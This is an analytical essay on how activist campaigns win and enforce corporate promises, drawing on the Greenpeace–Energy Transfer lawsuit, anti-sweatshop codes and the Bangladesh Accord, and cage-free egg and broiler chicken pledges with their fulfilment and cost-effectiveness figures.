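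Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether contrast with radicals makes moderates more appealing to the public. In two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, people supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but a radical agenda did not. The experiments measured what people said about the moderates, so they don't show that a company would concede more.

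Contrast with a radical group helps a moderate one only if people can tell the two apart. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) negotiated with McDonald's over animal welfare for nine years. During that time the Animal Rights Militia, a far more extreme group, damaged two of the company's restaurants in California, which could have made PETA more attractive to McDonald's. But critics have told congressional hearings that PETA supported a periodical linked to the Animal Liberation Front, which has carried out illegal attacks. If the public or the courts believe the two are connected, PETA may share the blame.

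Extremists can also spoil a deal by ignoring it. A company partners with a moderate group partly because it expects fewer attacks, so the partnership is worth less if the attacks continue. It also seldom protects the company from campaigns on other issues. Unions kept campaigning against Walmart over its treatment of organised labour while it worked with environmentalists. Before offering a company peace, a moderate group should be clear that it can speak only for itself.

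### Energy Transfer's lawsuit against Greenpeace

In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped in North Dakota to support the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared that the Dakota Access oil pipeline would endanger its water. Some tried to block construction, and police made hundreds of arrests. Energy Transfer, the pipeline's developer, sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017. After a judge dismissed that case, the company sued in state court in 2019.

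In March 2025 a jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay about $667 million. It found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and damaged its reputation with false statements, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million and made it final in February 2026. The reduced award is still far more than the cash and assets Greenpeace USA has reported.

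Energy Transfer argues that Greenpeace turned a small, disorganised local dispute into a campaign for its own purposes. AP's *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer accused Greenpeace of paying and training protesters, passing on information about the pipeline's route, and sending lockboxes, which people use to attach themselves to machinery. If that is true, the lawsuit concerns much more than criticism. The company also points out that the jury was unanimous after a trial of more than three weeks.

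Greenpeace replies that no evidence supported those claims and that it had little or no involvement in the protests. Greenpeace (2026) accuses the company of trying to erase the leadership of Indigenous activists. It also calls the case a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), a suit intended to silence critics. When Greenpeace asked for a new trial, it argued that the jury instructions contained serious errors and that many local jurors had bad memories of the protests and lived in an economy dependent on energy.

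On November 2, 2026, Gion refused the request, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial. He left the alleged legal errors for the appeal, so his refusal doesn't settle whether the verdict was legally sound. Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

Greenpeace International had also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands shortly before the trial, using a new EU directive against SLAPPs. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that the Dutch suit was partly an attack on the jury's verdict. National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026) explains that the ruling still allowed claims about matters the North Dakota case hadn't decided, such as the dismissed federal lawsuit.

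In June a Dutch court held that the directive didn't apply, because Energy Transfer had started its American lawsuits before the directive took effect. But the court kept the case under ordinary Dutch law and refused to wait for the American appeal, according to Mondaq's *Amsterdam District Court Renders Interim Judgment In International Anti-SLAPP Dispute*. In August Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw its claims that the North Dakota lawsuit had no legal basis, and barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict.

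A small chance of such a judgment could outweigh everything else in a campaign's budget. A 1 per cent risk of owing $345 million has an expected cost of $3.45 million, more than the Rainforest Action Network's whole annual budget in the early 2000s. A group can't pay more than it owns, so the practical danger is that it has to close. Even a weak case can force a group to close, as X's lawsuit did to the advertisers' alliance GARM.

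The two main findings against Greenpeace suggest different precautions. Keeping evidence for every factual claim about a company helps against a defamation suit, but not against an accusation that the group incited other people's crimes. For that, a group needs clear rules about what its staff may fund, supply or teach at protests it doesn't control. These rules can only reduce the risk, since Greenpeace's denial of involvement didn't persuade the jury.

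Energy Transfer's pipeline was already carrying oil long before the verdict, so the lawsuit is little evidence of whether pressure could have stopped construction. It may have more effect on the next campaign, since a company that fights back looks less likely to give in.

The pipeline also has political defenders. Bowie (2026) reports in *23 States Look To Defend Pipeline From Tribe's Shutdown Bid* that the attorneys general of 23 states asked in November 2026 to defend it in a separate lawsuit by the tribe. They argued that federal agencies wouldn't adequately represent their states' economic interests. The company may not have asked them to step in, but for a campaigner that matters less than the states' own interest in the oil, which would remain even if Energy Transfer wanted to settle.

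## Getting promises kept in factories: the anti-sweatshop campaigns

Clothing and shoe brands gave in to campaigners more readily than Energy Transfer did, but they didn't directly control what they were promising. Most owned few factories and bought from suppliers in poorer countries, who hired the workers and set their pay and hours. A brand could promise decent conditions in good faith without knowing whether its suppliers provided them.

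### From exposure to codes of conduct

In the early 1990s Jeff Ballinger, an American labour activist, publicised the low wages at Indonesian factories that made Nike's shoes. Nike at first replied that it didn't own the factories. Campaigners kept pressing Nike because its brand was so well known, and they soon targeted other famous names. In 1996 they revealed that girls in Honduras had sewn clothes for a Walmart line named after Kathie Lee Gifford, a television presenter. In 1998 Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised to raise the minimum age for workers and to involve outside groups in inspections.

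The usual concession was a code of conduct, a list of standards that a brand requires its suppliers to meet on matters such as child labour, pay and working hours. Brands checked compliance through social audits, in which inspectors visit a factory, read its records and interview some of its workers.

Students had more leverage than ordinary shoppers because American universities license their names and logos to clothing companies. A university can write labour standards into the licence and end it if the company breaks them. In 1998 students formed United Students Against Sweatshops, and the next year they occupied offices at several universities to demand that licensees publish their factories' addresses. Many universities joined the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body with companies on its board. The students thought companies had too much influence over it, so in 2000 they helped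 set up the Worker Rights Consortium, which has no companies on its board and investigates workers' complaints.

In 2009 Russell Athletic, a maker of university sportswear, closed a Honduran factory whose workers had formed a union. Nearly 100 universities ended or suspended their licences with the company, which agreed to open a new factory and offer the 1,200 workers their jobs back.

### What the campaigns did for Indonesian workers

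Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, studied whether the campaigns had helped workers in Indonesia. Wages there would have risen anyway, because the government doubled the real minimum wage in the 1990s after the United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges. But the minimum wage applied to all manufacturing, while campaigners concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

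campaign effect = wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries − wage growth at such plants in other industries

*Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that unskilled workers' real wages rose 10 to 20 per cent more in the targeted industries between 1990 and 1996. Together, the campaigns and the minimum wage raised real wages at targeted plants by as much as 50 per cent.

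The published version also found that investment and profits fell and smaller plants became more likely to close, but it found no significant effect on employment. In the earlier version, hiring at surviving plants made up for the jobs lost at those that closed, though the people hired weren't necessarily those who had lost their jobs. The minimum wage, by contrast, reduced unskilled employment by up to 10 percentage points.

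The targeted industries may have avoided job losses because they were growing. In *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), Harrison and Scorse attribute the net growth in jobs at foreign-owned and exporting companies to rising demand for clothing and shoes. A similar wage increase in a shrinking industry might have caused more job losses. Makioka (2021), however, finds that the campaigns reduced employment at multinational companies in Indonesia. According to Makioka, the earlier work missed these losses because it compared companies that differed in other ways.

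### Why inspections disappointed

Richard Locke, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got access to Nike's audit records. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. The published version, which covers 1998 to 2005, concludes that monitoring alone produced only limited results, despite substantial effort by Nike.

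A model that Harrison and Scorse borrowed from research on minimum wages helps explain why. Let g be what a factory saves by underpaying its workers, m the chance that someone catches it, and F the penalty. If a factory that gets caught must pay the proper wage as well as the penalty, it obeys the rule when

m × F ≥ (1 − m) × g

If underpaying saves $100,000 and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the penalty must be at least $900,000 (0.9 × 100,000 ÷ 0.1). If the chance is 50 per cent, a penalty of $100,000 is enough.

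Social audits often raised neither m nor F by much. Inspectors usually announced their visits, so managers could unlock the fire exits, send under-age workers home and tell the others what to say. Some factories kept a second set of time sheets for auditors. When an audit did find violations, the brand was often reluctant to drop a supplier that was cheap and punctual. If the brand bought only a tenth of the factory's output, losing those orders might cost the factory less than complying.

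Brands also caused some of the violations themselves. Suppose an order needs 200,000 hours of work and the factory has 1,000 workers. Over four weeks, each must work 50 hours a week. If the buyer changes the design, delaying the start by a week, but keeps the delivery date, each must work nearly 67 hours a week, which violates a code with a 60-hour limit. The factory can refuse the order, send some of the work to a factory that nobody inspects, or falsify its time sheets. A buyer that pushes down the price also raises g, because a factory with thin margins gains more from each wage it underpays.

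Even an honest audit may miss the differences that matter to workers. *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) compared two Mexican factories that made similar clothes for Nike under the same code and received similar audit scores. Working conditions were considerably better at one, which organised its work and managed its staff differently. The wider Nike study found more improvement where suppliers also got help with scheduling and quality. Nike may have given that help to suppliers that were already improving, but the finding fits the problem with deadlines.

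Some audits missed deadly hazards. The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there in September 2012. Auditors had also visited factories inside Rana Plaza, but they checked labour conditions, not whether the building was sound. In *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says*, Swagath (2026) describes wage inspections that still fail to protect workers from underpayment.

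### How the Bangladesh Accord differed

Campaigners had drafted an alternative before Rana Plaza collapsed. Gap helped shape the text in 2011, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, but announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its suppliers itself. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed, but the agreement needed four companies to take effect. The unions therefore had a text ready when the building fell in April 2013, and within about three weeks brands including H&M, Tesco and Marks & Spencer had agreed to an expanded version. Walmart and Gap stayed out, according to *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013). The two retailers and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which no union signed.

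The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and trade unions. A union could bring a complaint against a brand to a committee, which had 21 days to decide. The committee had equal numbers of union and company representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country. Alford welcomed the agreement but criticised the drafting of the arbitration clause, which didn't even specify where an arbitrator would hear a case.

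An independent chief inspector ran the inspections, and neither brands nor unions could interfere unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks, along with any repair plan the factory had. Factories that together made at least 65 per cent of a brand's Bangladeshi production had to accept full inspection and carry out repairs. The rest got an initial inspection and had to make repairs if it showed they were high-risk.

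If a supplier refused to cooperate, a brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. This threat grew as more brands joined, because a factory that lost one customer for safety reasons could expect to lose others. By July 2015 there were 220 signatories, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

Brands also had to help make the repairs affordable, whether by paying higher prices, lending money, finding outside funding or paying for the work directly. For the first two years, they had to keep ordering at least as much as before from their main suppliers, as long as this was commercially viable. Without that clause, a brand could have met its safety obligations by moving its orders to another country. Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months.

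In 2016 the unions used their right to sue and took two brands, whose names remain confidential, to arbitration for failing to get suppliers' factories repaired on time and failing to help with the cost. Both settled, and in January 2018 one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. Kalpona Akter, a Bangladeshi labour organiser, told Dazed that under the Accord workers could now refuse to return to a cracked building until someone fixed it.

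### How much the factories repaired

Towards the end of the first Accord, factories had fixed or reported fixing 81 per cent of the hazards found in their initial inspections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. More than 600 had completed at least 90 per cent of their repairs, but only 107 had finished them all.

The latest figure is also 81 per cent, but this doesn't mean that repairs have stalled, because the two figures measure different things. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories as of June 2026, and more than a third of those hazards were found in later inspections. It counts only repairs that inspectors have verified, and it uses a method introduced in January 2026.

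An average that counts every hazard equally gives a missing sign the same weight as a weak column. Progress was slower on several items with high potential to save lives, including fire systems and structural work, and the verified rate for one of them was only 52 per cent. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025), 649 of 1,891 factories had a letter recognising that they had completed their initial repairs.

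By June 2026 factories had reported fixing 73 per cent of the faults in their boilers, but inspectors had confirmed fixes for only 13 per cent. Regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025, so most of the gap may be repairs that inspectors had not yet checked. Inspectors had been stricter about the 641 boilers with critical faults. They had confirmed repairs to 51 per cent of these, and the rest were shut down.

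These figures measure hazards rather than deaths. Bangladesh's garment industry hasn't had another collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza, but such disasters are too rare for their absence to show how many lives the Accord saved.

### A randomised test of safety committees

The best evidence that buyers can make factories safer comes from the Alliance. In 2013 Bangladesh began requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but barely enforced the law. By mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision had formed one, according to J-PAL, a research network.

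For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 buyers that had promised to enforce the committee requirement on their suppliers. The study covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance enforced the rule at about half of the factories, chosen at random, by checking that the committee existed and did its job, and the rest served as a comparison. Because of the random assignment, differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect better managers or richer customers, as they could in the Nike and Indonesian studies.

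VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* reports that enforcement significantly improved compliance with the law and slightly improved safety, with the safety gain also statistically significant. Columbia Business School adds that there was no detectable loss of efficiency. The effects were larger at factories that were already better managed, so enforcement alone may help least in the factories where workers need it most.

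### The Accord's successors

The Accord's signatories have renewed it several times. More than 190 brands signed a three-year version in 2018. In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions, took over the inspections. In 2021 some brands wanted to deal only with the council, which would have ended their legal obligations to the unions. Instead, they and the unions agreed on the International Accord, which kept those obligations, added an optional faster arbitration process and provided for expansion to other countries. A programme in Pakistan began in 2023.

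By September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories, the most so far. According to the Accord, its Bangladesh programme covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers. The country's garment industry employed more than four million. The Pakistani programme covered another 457 factories and about 525,000 workers.

A legally binding promise still lasts only as long as the contract. Hugo Boss, the German fashion company, didn't renew its membership in the Pakistan accord in January 2026. It said its own audits would continue, but unions and campaigners pointed to blocked exits and poor fire protection at its suppliers. In October it agreed to return from January 2027, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The Bangladesh agreement is due to expire on December 31, 2026. In September the parties were still preparing to negotiate its renewal,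 according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

### Whether the pressure cost workers their jobs

Critics object that safer factories and higher wages raise costs, so buyers go elsewhere and workers lose jobs that were better than their alternatives. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 per cent fewer garment jobs by 2017.

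These figures are shortfalls from how the industry would otherwise have grown, not falls from its 2013 level. The study estimates that growth using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of places chosen to match Bangladesh's path before the disaster. The method attributes to the campaigns anything else that held Bangladesh back after 2013, such as the 77 per cent rise in the minimum wage late that year and the political violence that disrupted business. Some of the missing factories may also have been too dangerous to keep open. The estimate is a reason to take the objection seriously, but it probably overstates the harm done by the safety agreements.

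Complying with buyers' social standards seems to bring a factory more orders. Distelhorst and Locke followed more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries and found that factories that achieved compliance received about 4 per cent more orders a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 7). The effect came mostly from clothing, where campaigners had been active longest. This doesn't rule out job losses across a country, since the compliant factories could have taken orders from their neighbours.

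Such losses are hard to measure. In November 2026 Bangladesh's garment workers won a 36 per cent rise in the minimum wage after weeks of protests. Factory owners said that orders worth $254 million had moved abroad, according to Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026). That is about 0.7 per cent of the industry's annual earnings. But the president of their association later said that much of the production may have moved within Bangladesh, Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain* reports.

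### Which promises companies kept

The Accord's arbitration clause probably explains less of the repair work than two features it shared with the Alliance. Both programmes had engineers inspecting buildings and many buyers prepared to drop the same factory, which ordinary social audits lacked. No union could take Alliance members to arbitration, yet when the Alliance closed in 2018, it said that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. The figure is the Alliance's own, and many of its factories also supplied Accord brands, so they may have been responding to the Accord's threats.

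Legal force mattered more for the brands' own promises than for factory repairs. A factory repaired its fire doors because it might otherwise lose its customers, but it couldn't make those customers help pay for the doors. The unions could, through arbitration. The brands' duty to help pay was one of the vaguest in the Accord, since it required only terms that made repairs "financially feasible". It was also harder to check than a repair, because inspecting a factory doesn't show whether a brand has paid enough for its shirts.

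The promises that lasted also gave power to the people who would suffer if a company broke them. Workers in Accord factories can complain to someone outside the factory, and their unions help run the programme. Under most codes of conduct, by contrast, the brand wrote the standard, chose the auditor and decided whether to act on the results, even when acting would raise its costs.

None of this has done much for wages, which the Accord doesn't cover. Bangladesh's factory owners expect the 2026 wage increase to add between 5 and 15 cents to the cost of each garment. One of them told Ajker Patrika that if brands refuse to pay more and go elsewhere, "there will be nothing we can do".

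## Getting promises kept on farms: cage-free eggs and broiler chickens

Checking a henhouse for cages is easier than checking whether a brand has paid enough for its shirts, so animal campaigners have been able to collect an unusually large set of comparable promises with deadlines. More than 2,750 companies have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and over 1,000 of those pledges fell due in 2025. Hundreds of companies have also made pledges about broilers (chickens raised for meat), but very few have kept them.

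### How the groups campaign

The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and the members of the Open Wing Alliance campaign in much the same way. The Humane League founded the alliance, an international coalition, in 2016. A group first asks a company privately to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company hasn't agreed by the group's deadline for an answer, the group goes public with petitions, protests, social media posts and footage from undercover investigations. It may also press the company's suppliers and business partners. *Tactics In Practice*, a Faunalytics research review for animal advocates, reports that experienced campaigners consider this one of the most dependable ways to overcome resistance. Once the company publishes a pledge, the group stops the campaign and starts tracking progress.

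Gathering the footage can cost more than negotiating. Šimčikas (2019), in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, estimates that Mercy For Animals spent $3.7 million on dealing with companies and about $6 million on investigations between 2012 and 2017, though many of the investigations weren't about chickens.

The campaigns probably caused many of the pledges. Faunalytics describes research by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, showing that large companies often announced pledges right after a campaign targeted them, sometimes in a joint press release with the group. When nobody was campaigning, companies stopped making pledges. But no database records which companies each group approached, when and how, so nobody can measure how much of the change was due to pressure.

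### Why one pledge brought others

In March 2015 a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills was still largely endorsing "enriched" cages, which are slightly bigger and have a perch and a nest box. Later that year McDonald's promised to go cage-free, and other companies followed. By 2018 the 230 American companies with pledges used about 225 million hens a year, nearly 70 per cent of the national flock, according to a government estimate that Šimčikas cites.

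After McDonald's made its pledge, its rivals faced less of a competitive disadvantage if they agreed too, and they could see that even a very large company had given in. Demand from such a large buyer also gave egg producers a reason to build cage-free barns, which made it harder for other companies to argue that there would be no supply. Some companies already expected producers to change because of a California law against battery cages.

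Pledging was also cheap because the deadline was far away. Suppose that cage-free eggs would cost a company an extra $10 million a year for ever, and that it discounts future costs at 8 per cent a year. Switching immediately would cost $125 million in today's money (10 ÷ 0.08). Switching in ten years would cost only $58 million (125 ÷ 1.08¹⁰), and many of the executives who made the promise would have left by then. Deferring the cost and leaving it to later executives makes a pledge easier to win, but also makes the company less likely to keep it.

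### How many companies kept their promises

By July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the cage-free pledges due in 2024 or earlier, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), an article for The Humane League. The Humane League considered this a good sign for the pledges due in 2025, but Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64 per cent of all pledges due by the end of 2025.

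Even 64 per cent flatters the companies with 2025 deadlines, because it includes those that had finished earlier. The 92 per cent figure covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. If about 93 per cent of those had finished by February 2026, and another 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025, then only about 31 per cent of the 2025 group had reported finishing:

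(0.64 × 2,147 − 0.93 × 1,147) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.31

This is a rough estimate, since the two counts may not cover the same companies. EggTrack, a separate tracker of large food companies, found that 48 per cent of 415 pledges due in 2025 had been met, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. On either count, most companies with a 2025 deadline had not shown that they met it. Companies that chose early deadlines probably expected an easy switch, so their success was a poor guide to how the rest would do.

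American hens have nonetheless left cages in large numbers. The figures below for 2016 and 2019 come from Šimčikas, and the 2025 figure comes from Poultry Times (2026). The July 2026 share is the US Department of Agriculture's estimate of the number of cage-free hens (USDA, 2026) divided by the total of 312 million egg-laying hens in its *Chickens and Eggs* report (2026).

| Date | Cage-free hens in the US | Share of the flock |
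|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Just under 17 million | 5.7% |
| June 2019 | 66.7 million | 19.8% |
| February 2025 | 122.6 million | 42.1% |
| July 2026 | 148.8 million | 48% |

The 2016 figure may be too low. *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat*, a 2025 newsletter from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds these campaigns, puts the cage-free share a decade earlier at about 13 per cent. The difference may be because some counts leave out organic hens. The increase is large either way, but one researcher estimated that the pledges required 75 per cent of American hens to be cage-free by 2025.

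State laws and changes in demand also contributed to the growth. A study of 44 countries over 13 years, described by Faunalytics, tried to separate the effects of pledges and laws. Each new pledge was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in a country's share of cage-free hens, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges. Companies may be more willing to make pledges where farmers are already giving up cages, which would make the pledges look more effective than they were.

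### How the trackers count

Campaign groups run the main trackers. The Open Wing Alliance publishes an annual report on fulfilment, and Compassion in World Farming runs EggTrack. A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. The groups may check its published reports, ask its suppliers or rely on an outside audit, but they have no inspectors comparable to the engineers who inspected Bangladesh's factories.

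How a tracker counts companies that don't report their progress can considerably change the fulfilment rate. Suppose that 100 companies promised to go cage-free by 2025. Sixty publish their progress, 48 of which have finished, and the other 40 publish nothing. A tracker that leaves out the silent companies reports a fulfilment rate of 80 per cent (48 ÷ 60), while one that counts them as unfinished reports 48 per cent. The true rate could be higher than 48 per cent, since some silent companies may have finished without announcing it, but companies generally like to publicise good news.

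Both rates also give a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket giant. If each of the 48 finishers uses 100,000 hens and each of the other 52 uses 400,000, the finishers account for only 19 per cent of the hens (4.8 million out of 25.6 million). When Betts presented the alliance's 92 per cent figure on an online forum, a reader asked for a count weighted by hens for this reason. A commenter also pointed out that the previous year's figure of 89 per cent used data up to April, while the new one used data up to July, giving late companies three more months. Betts replied that the rate would have risen even with April data.

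Averages among companies that report their progress can look even better. The British companies that EggTrack follows have moved an average of 97 per cent of their eggs to cage-free, but this leaves out pledges without reported progress, and only 31 of the 49 companies have finished switching. The caterer Sodexo's British and Irish business is 99 per cent cage-free for whole eggs but 59 per cent for liquid, dried and other processed eggs, which its customers don't see.

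A company can also reach 100 per cent while still buying some caged eggs. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) counts the pledge of Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and cafés in airports and stations, as completely fulfilled. In Asia, 38 per cent of the company's total is credits, which means it pays for cage-free production elsewhere to offset caged eggs it buys. Credits can help as many hens as buying the eggs directly if the farmer wouldn't have gone cage-free without the payment.

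### Bird flu, egg prices and postponed deadlines

Many of the American companies that broke their promises blamed a shortage of eggs. The country's egg farms had lost 151.2 million hens to bird flu, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026), and Agri-Pulse reports a retail price of $5.90 a dozen in early 2025. The distributor US Foods and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A both blamed the disease for their missed targets.

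Open Philanthropy replies that neither company had made much progress before the outbreak, and that the supply of caged eggs had fallen more than the supply of cage-free eggs. In a survey of large American producers, about half expected no shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected only brief ones. The shortage had also passed by April 2026, when a dozen eggs cost $2.25, but companies didn't return to their old promises. In August The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) listed Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the manufacturers that had removed their policies, while Hershey, Danone and Campbell's had fulfilled theirs.

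American supermarkets matter most because they sell more than half of the country's eggs. Walmart, Kroger and Target retreated from their pledges, although Costco and Amazon kept theirs. Target said cage-free eggs were too expensive for families. At one of its Chicago stores, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69, compared with $2.99 for caged eggs. Yet cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more per dozen to produce, and Target sold them for $2.99 in Michigan, where the law bans caged eggs.

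These were a few prices at one time, but they may help explain why supermarkets resist. A store that sells both kinds can charge a premium to shoppers who care about hens and still attract those who want the cheapest eggs. If it drops caged eggs, it must give up that premium or risk losing bargain hunters to a rival. The profit it would give up is therefore larger than the extra 19 cents. Target also had an excuse for not switching, because it had promised to do so by 2025 "pending available supply".

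Some companies have changed their promises instead of openly breaking them. Of the 852 pledges that EggTrack follows, companies have postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50, about one in six in total.

Other companies have kept their promises in the West but missed or narrowed them elsewhere. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, lists ten companies that had promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025 but hadn't confirmed that they were in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels meet its commitment but none in Greater China do. Unilever reports being 100 per cent cage-free in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 per cent, and it plans to end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Sodexo has given itself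 until as late as 2035 in some countries. The harm can also move between countries, since dealers have sold cages banned in Europe to farms in Africa.

Campaigners have responded by naming companies and campaigning again. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) published a list of "Rotten Eggs" that included Krispy Kreme, Shake Shack and McDonald's in South Korea. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize had postponed its 2025 cage-free deadline by seven years, and after a campaign it committed again to going cage-free by 2032. Faunalytics calls this a success, but 2032 was already the postponed deadline, so campaigners seem to have won a firmer promise but no earlier deadline.

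Setting the same deadline for so many companies probably weakened the threat of a campaign against any one of them. If nearly 700 companies are late and campaigners can run 20 campaigns a year, the average late company has about a 3 per cent chance of facing one that year. Staggered deadlines would let a group concentrate on a few companies at a time. Annual targets would also help, because campaigners could act when a company first fell behind instead of ten years after it made the pledge. The Humane League now asks late companies for annual targets.

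### Why broiler pledges have done worse

Since 2016 campaigners have asked companies to adopt the Better Chicken Commitment, known in Europe as the European Chicken Commitment. It requires more space for each bird, better housing, a less painful method of slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside audits. Ordinary broilers grow so fast that many have trouble walking, so the breed requirement is one of the most important, but companies resist it most.

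By February 2026 companies had reported fulfilling 6 per cent of the broiler pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 64 per cent of the cage-free ones. The broiler rate was 35 per cent in Europe and 1 per cent in North America. Seventy-six per cent of the companies hadn't published any progress. More pledges were due in 2026, but Ingredients Network's *Animal welfare standards remain a worry as chicken commitments wane* (2025) reported that very few of Europe's 93 most influential food companies would meet that deadline in full.

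Extra production costs don't fully explain the difference. Chicken that meets the commitment costs 6 to 22 per cent more to produce, while American producers put the extra cost of cage-free eggs at 8 to 19 per cent or more. These ranges overlap, although the same percentage increase matters more to a restaurant that sells mostly chicken than to one that uses eggs only in some sandwiches.

The broiler commitment is harder to carry out because it combines five changes, and a company can make the easier ones and stop. Many British companies have given chickens more space without changing the breed, and Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* says that breed change lags far behind the other requirements across Europe. Slower-growing birds need more feed, land and time, so companies can argue that the change is worse for the climate. If a restaurant buys only wings, its supplier also has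 to find someone willing to pay extra for the rest of the bird.

Partial progress still helps chickens, but a single fulfilment rate doesn't show it. Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare* describes a tracker that scores companies on each requirement separately. The tracker covers 107 companies that could affect more than 794 million chickens a year, and it helps campaigners see what to ask for next.

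The Dutch chicken market shows that companies can change breeds when they work together. Faunalytics reports that Dutch producers now meet a standard stricter than the Better Chicken Commitment, and attributes this to cooperation along the whole supply chain. But chicken breasts from these breeds cost Dutch shoppers about $1 to $2 more per pound than conventional ones.

### How much a dollar achieved

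Šimčikas's estimate covers all the cage-free and broiler pledges that groups won between 2005 and 2018. In outline, the calculation is:

years of chicken life affected per dollar = (chickens alive at one time that the pledges would help × follow-through × years the change lasts) ÷ spending

The main inputs are ranges that Šimčikas was 90 per cent confident contained the true value.

| Input | Cage-free pledges | Broiler pledges |
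|---|---|---|
| Chickens covered | 240–390 million hens | 200 million–1.1 billion a year in the US, 90–240 million elsewhere |
| Follow-through | 48–84% | 1–94%, with a mean of 24% |
| Years the change lasts | 4–36, with a mean of 15 | 4–36, with a mean of 15 |
| Spending | $36–84 million | $16–42 million |

The number of hens excludes those that would have been cage-free anyway. Šimčikas assumed that 18 to 26 per cent of American eggs would have become cage-free without the campaigns, mostly because of state laws. For other countries, the assumption was 20 to 50 per cent of the eggs covered by pledges.

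The typical values for hens give about 52 years of life per dollar (315 million × 0.66 × 15 ÷ $60 million). Broilers live for only about six weeks, so 815 million a year is equivalent to about 94 million alive at any time, which gives about 12 years per dollar (94 million × 0.24 × 15 ÷ $29 million). Dividing the two programmes' total years by their total spending gives about 39 years per dollar. Šimčikas combined the full ranges, so the published estimate runs from 9 to 120 years per dollar.

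Later data lower the estimate. If 22 per cent of American hens would have been cage-free anyway, they account for 69 million of the 148.8 million cage-free hens in July 2026. The remaining 80 million are about 43 per cent of the number that full follow-through would have helped, near the low end of Šimčikas's forecast of 33 to 85 per cent for the United States. Even 43 per cent is a generous estimate of the campaigns' effect, because more states have since passed laws of their own. Using it lowers the result for hens from 52 years per dollar to about 45. If broiler follow-through is 6 per cent instead of 24, the result for broilers falls from 12 to 3, although this ignores partial progress. The combined result is then about 31.

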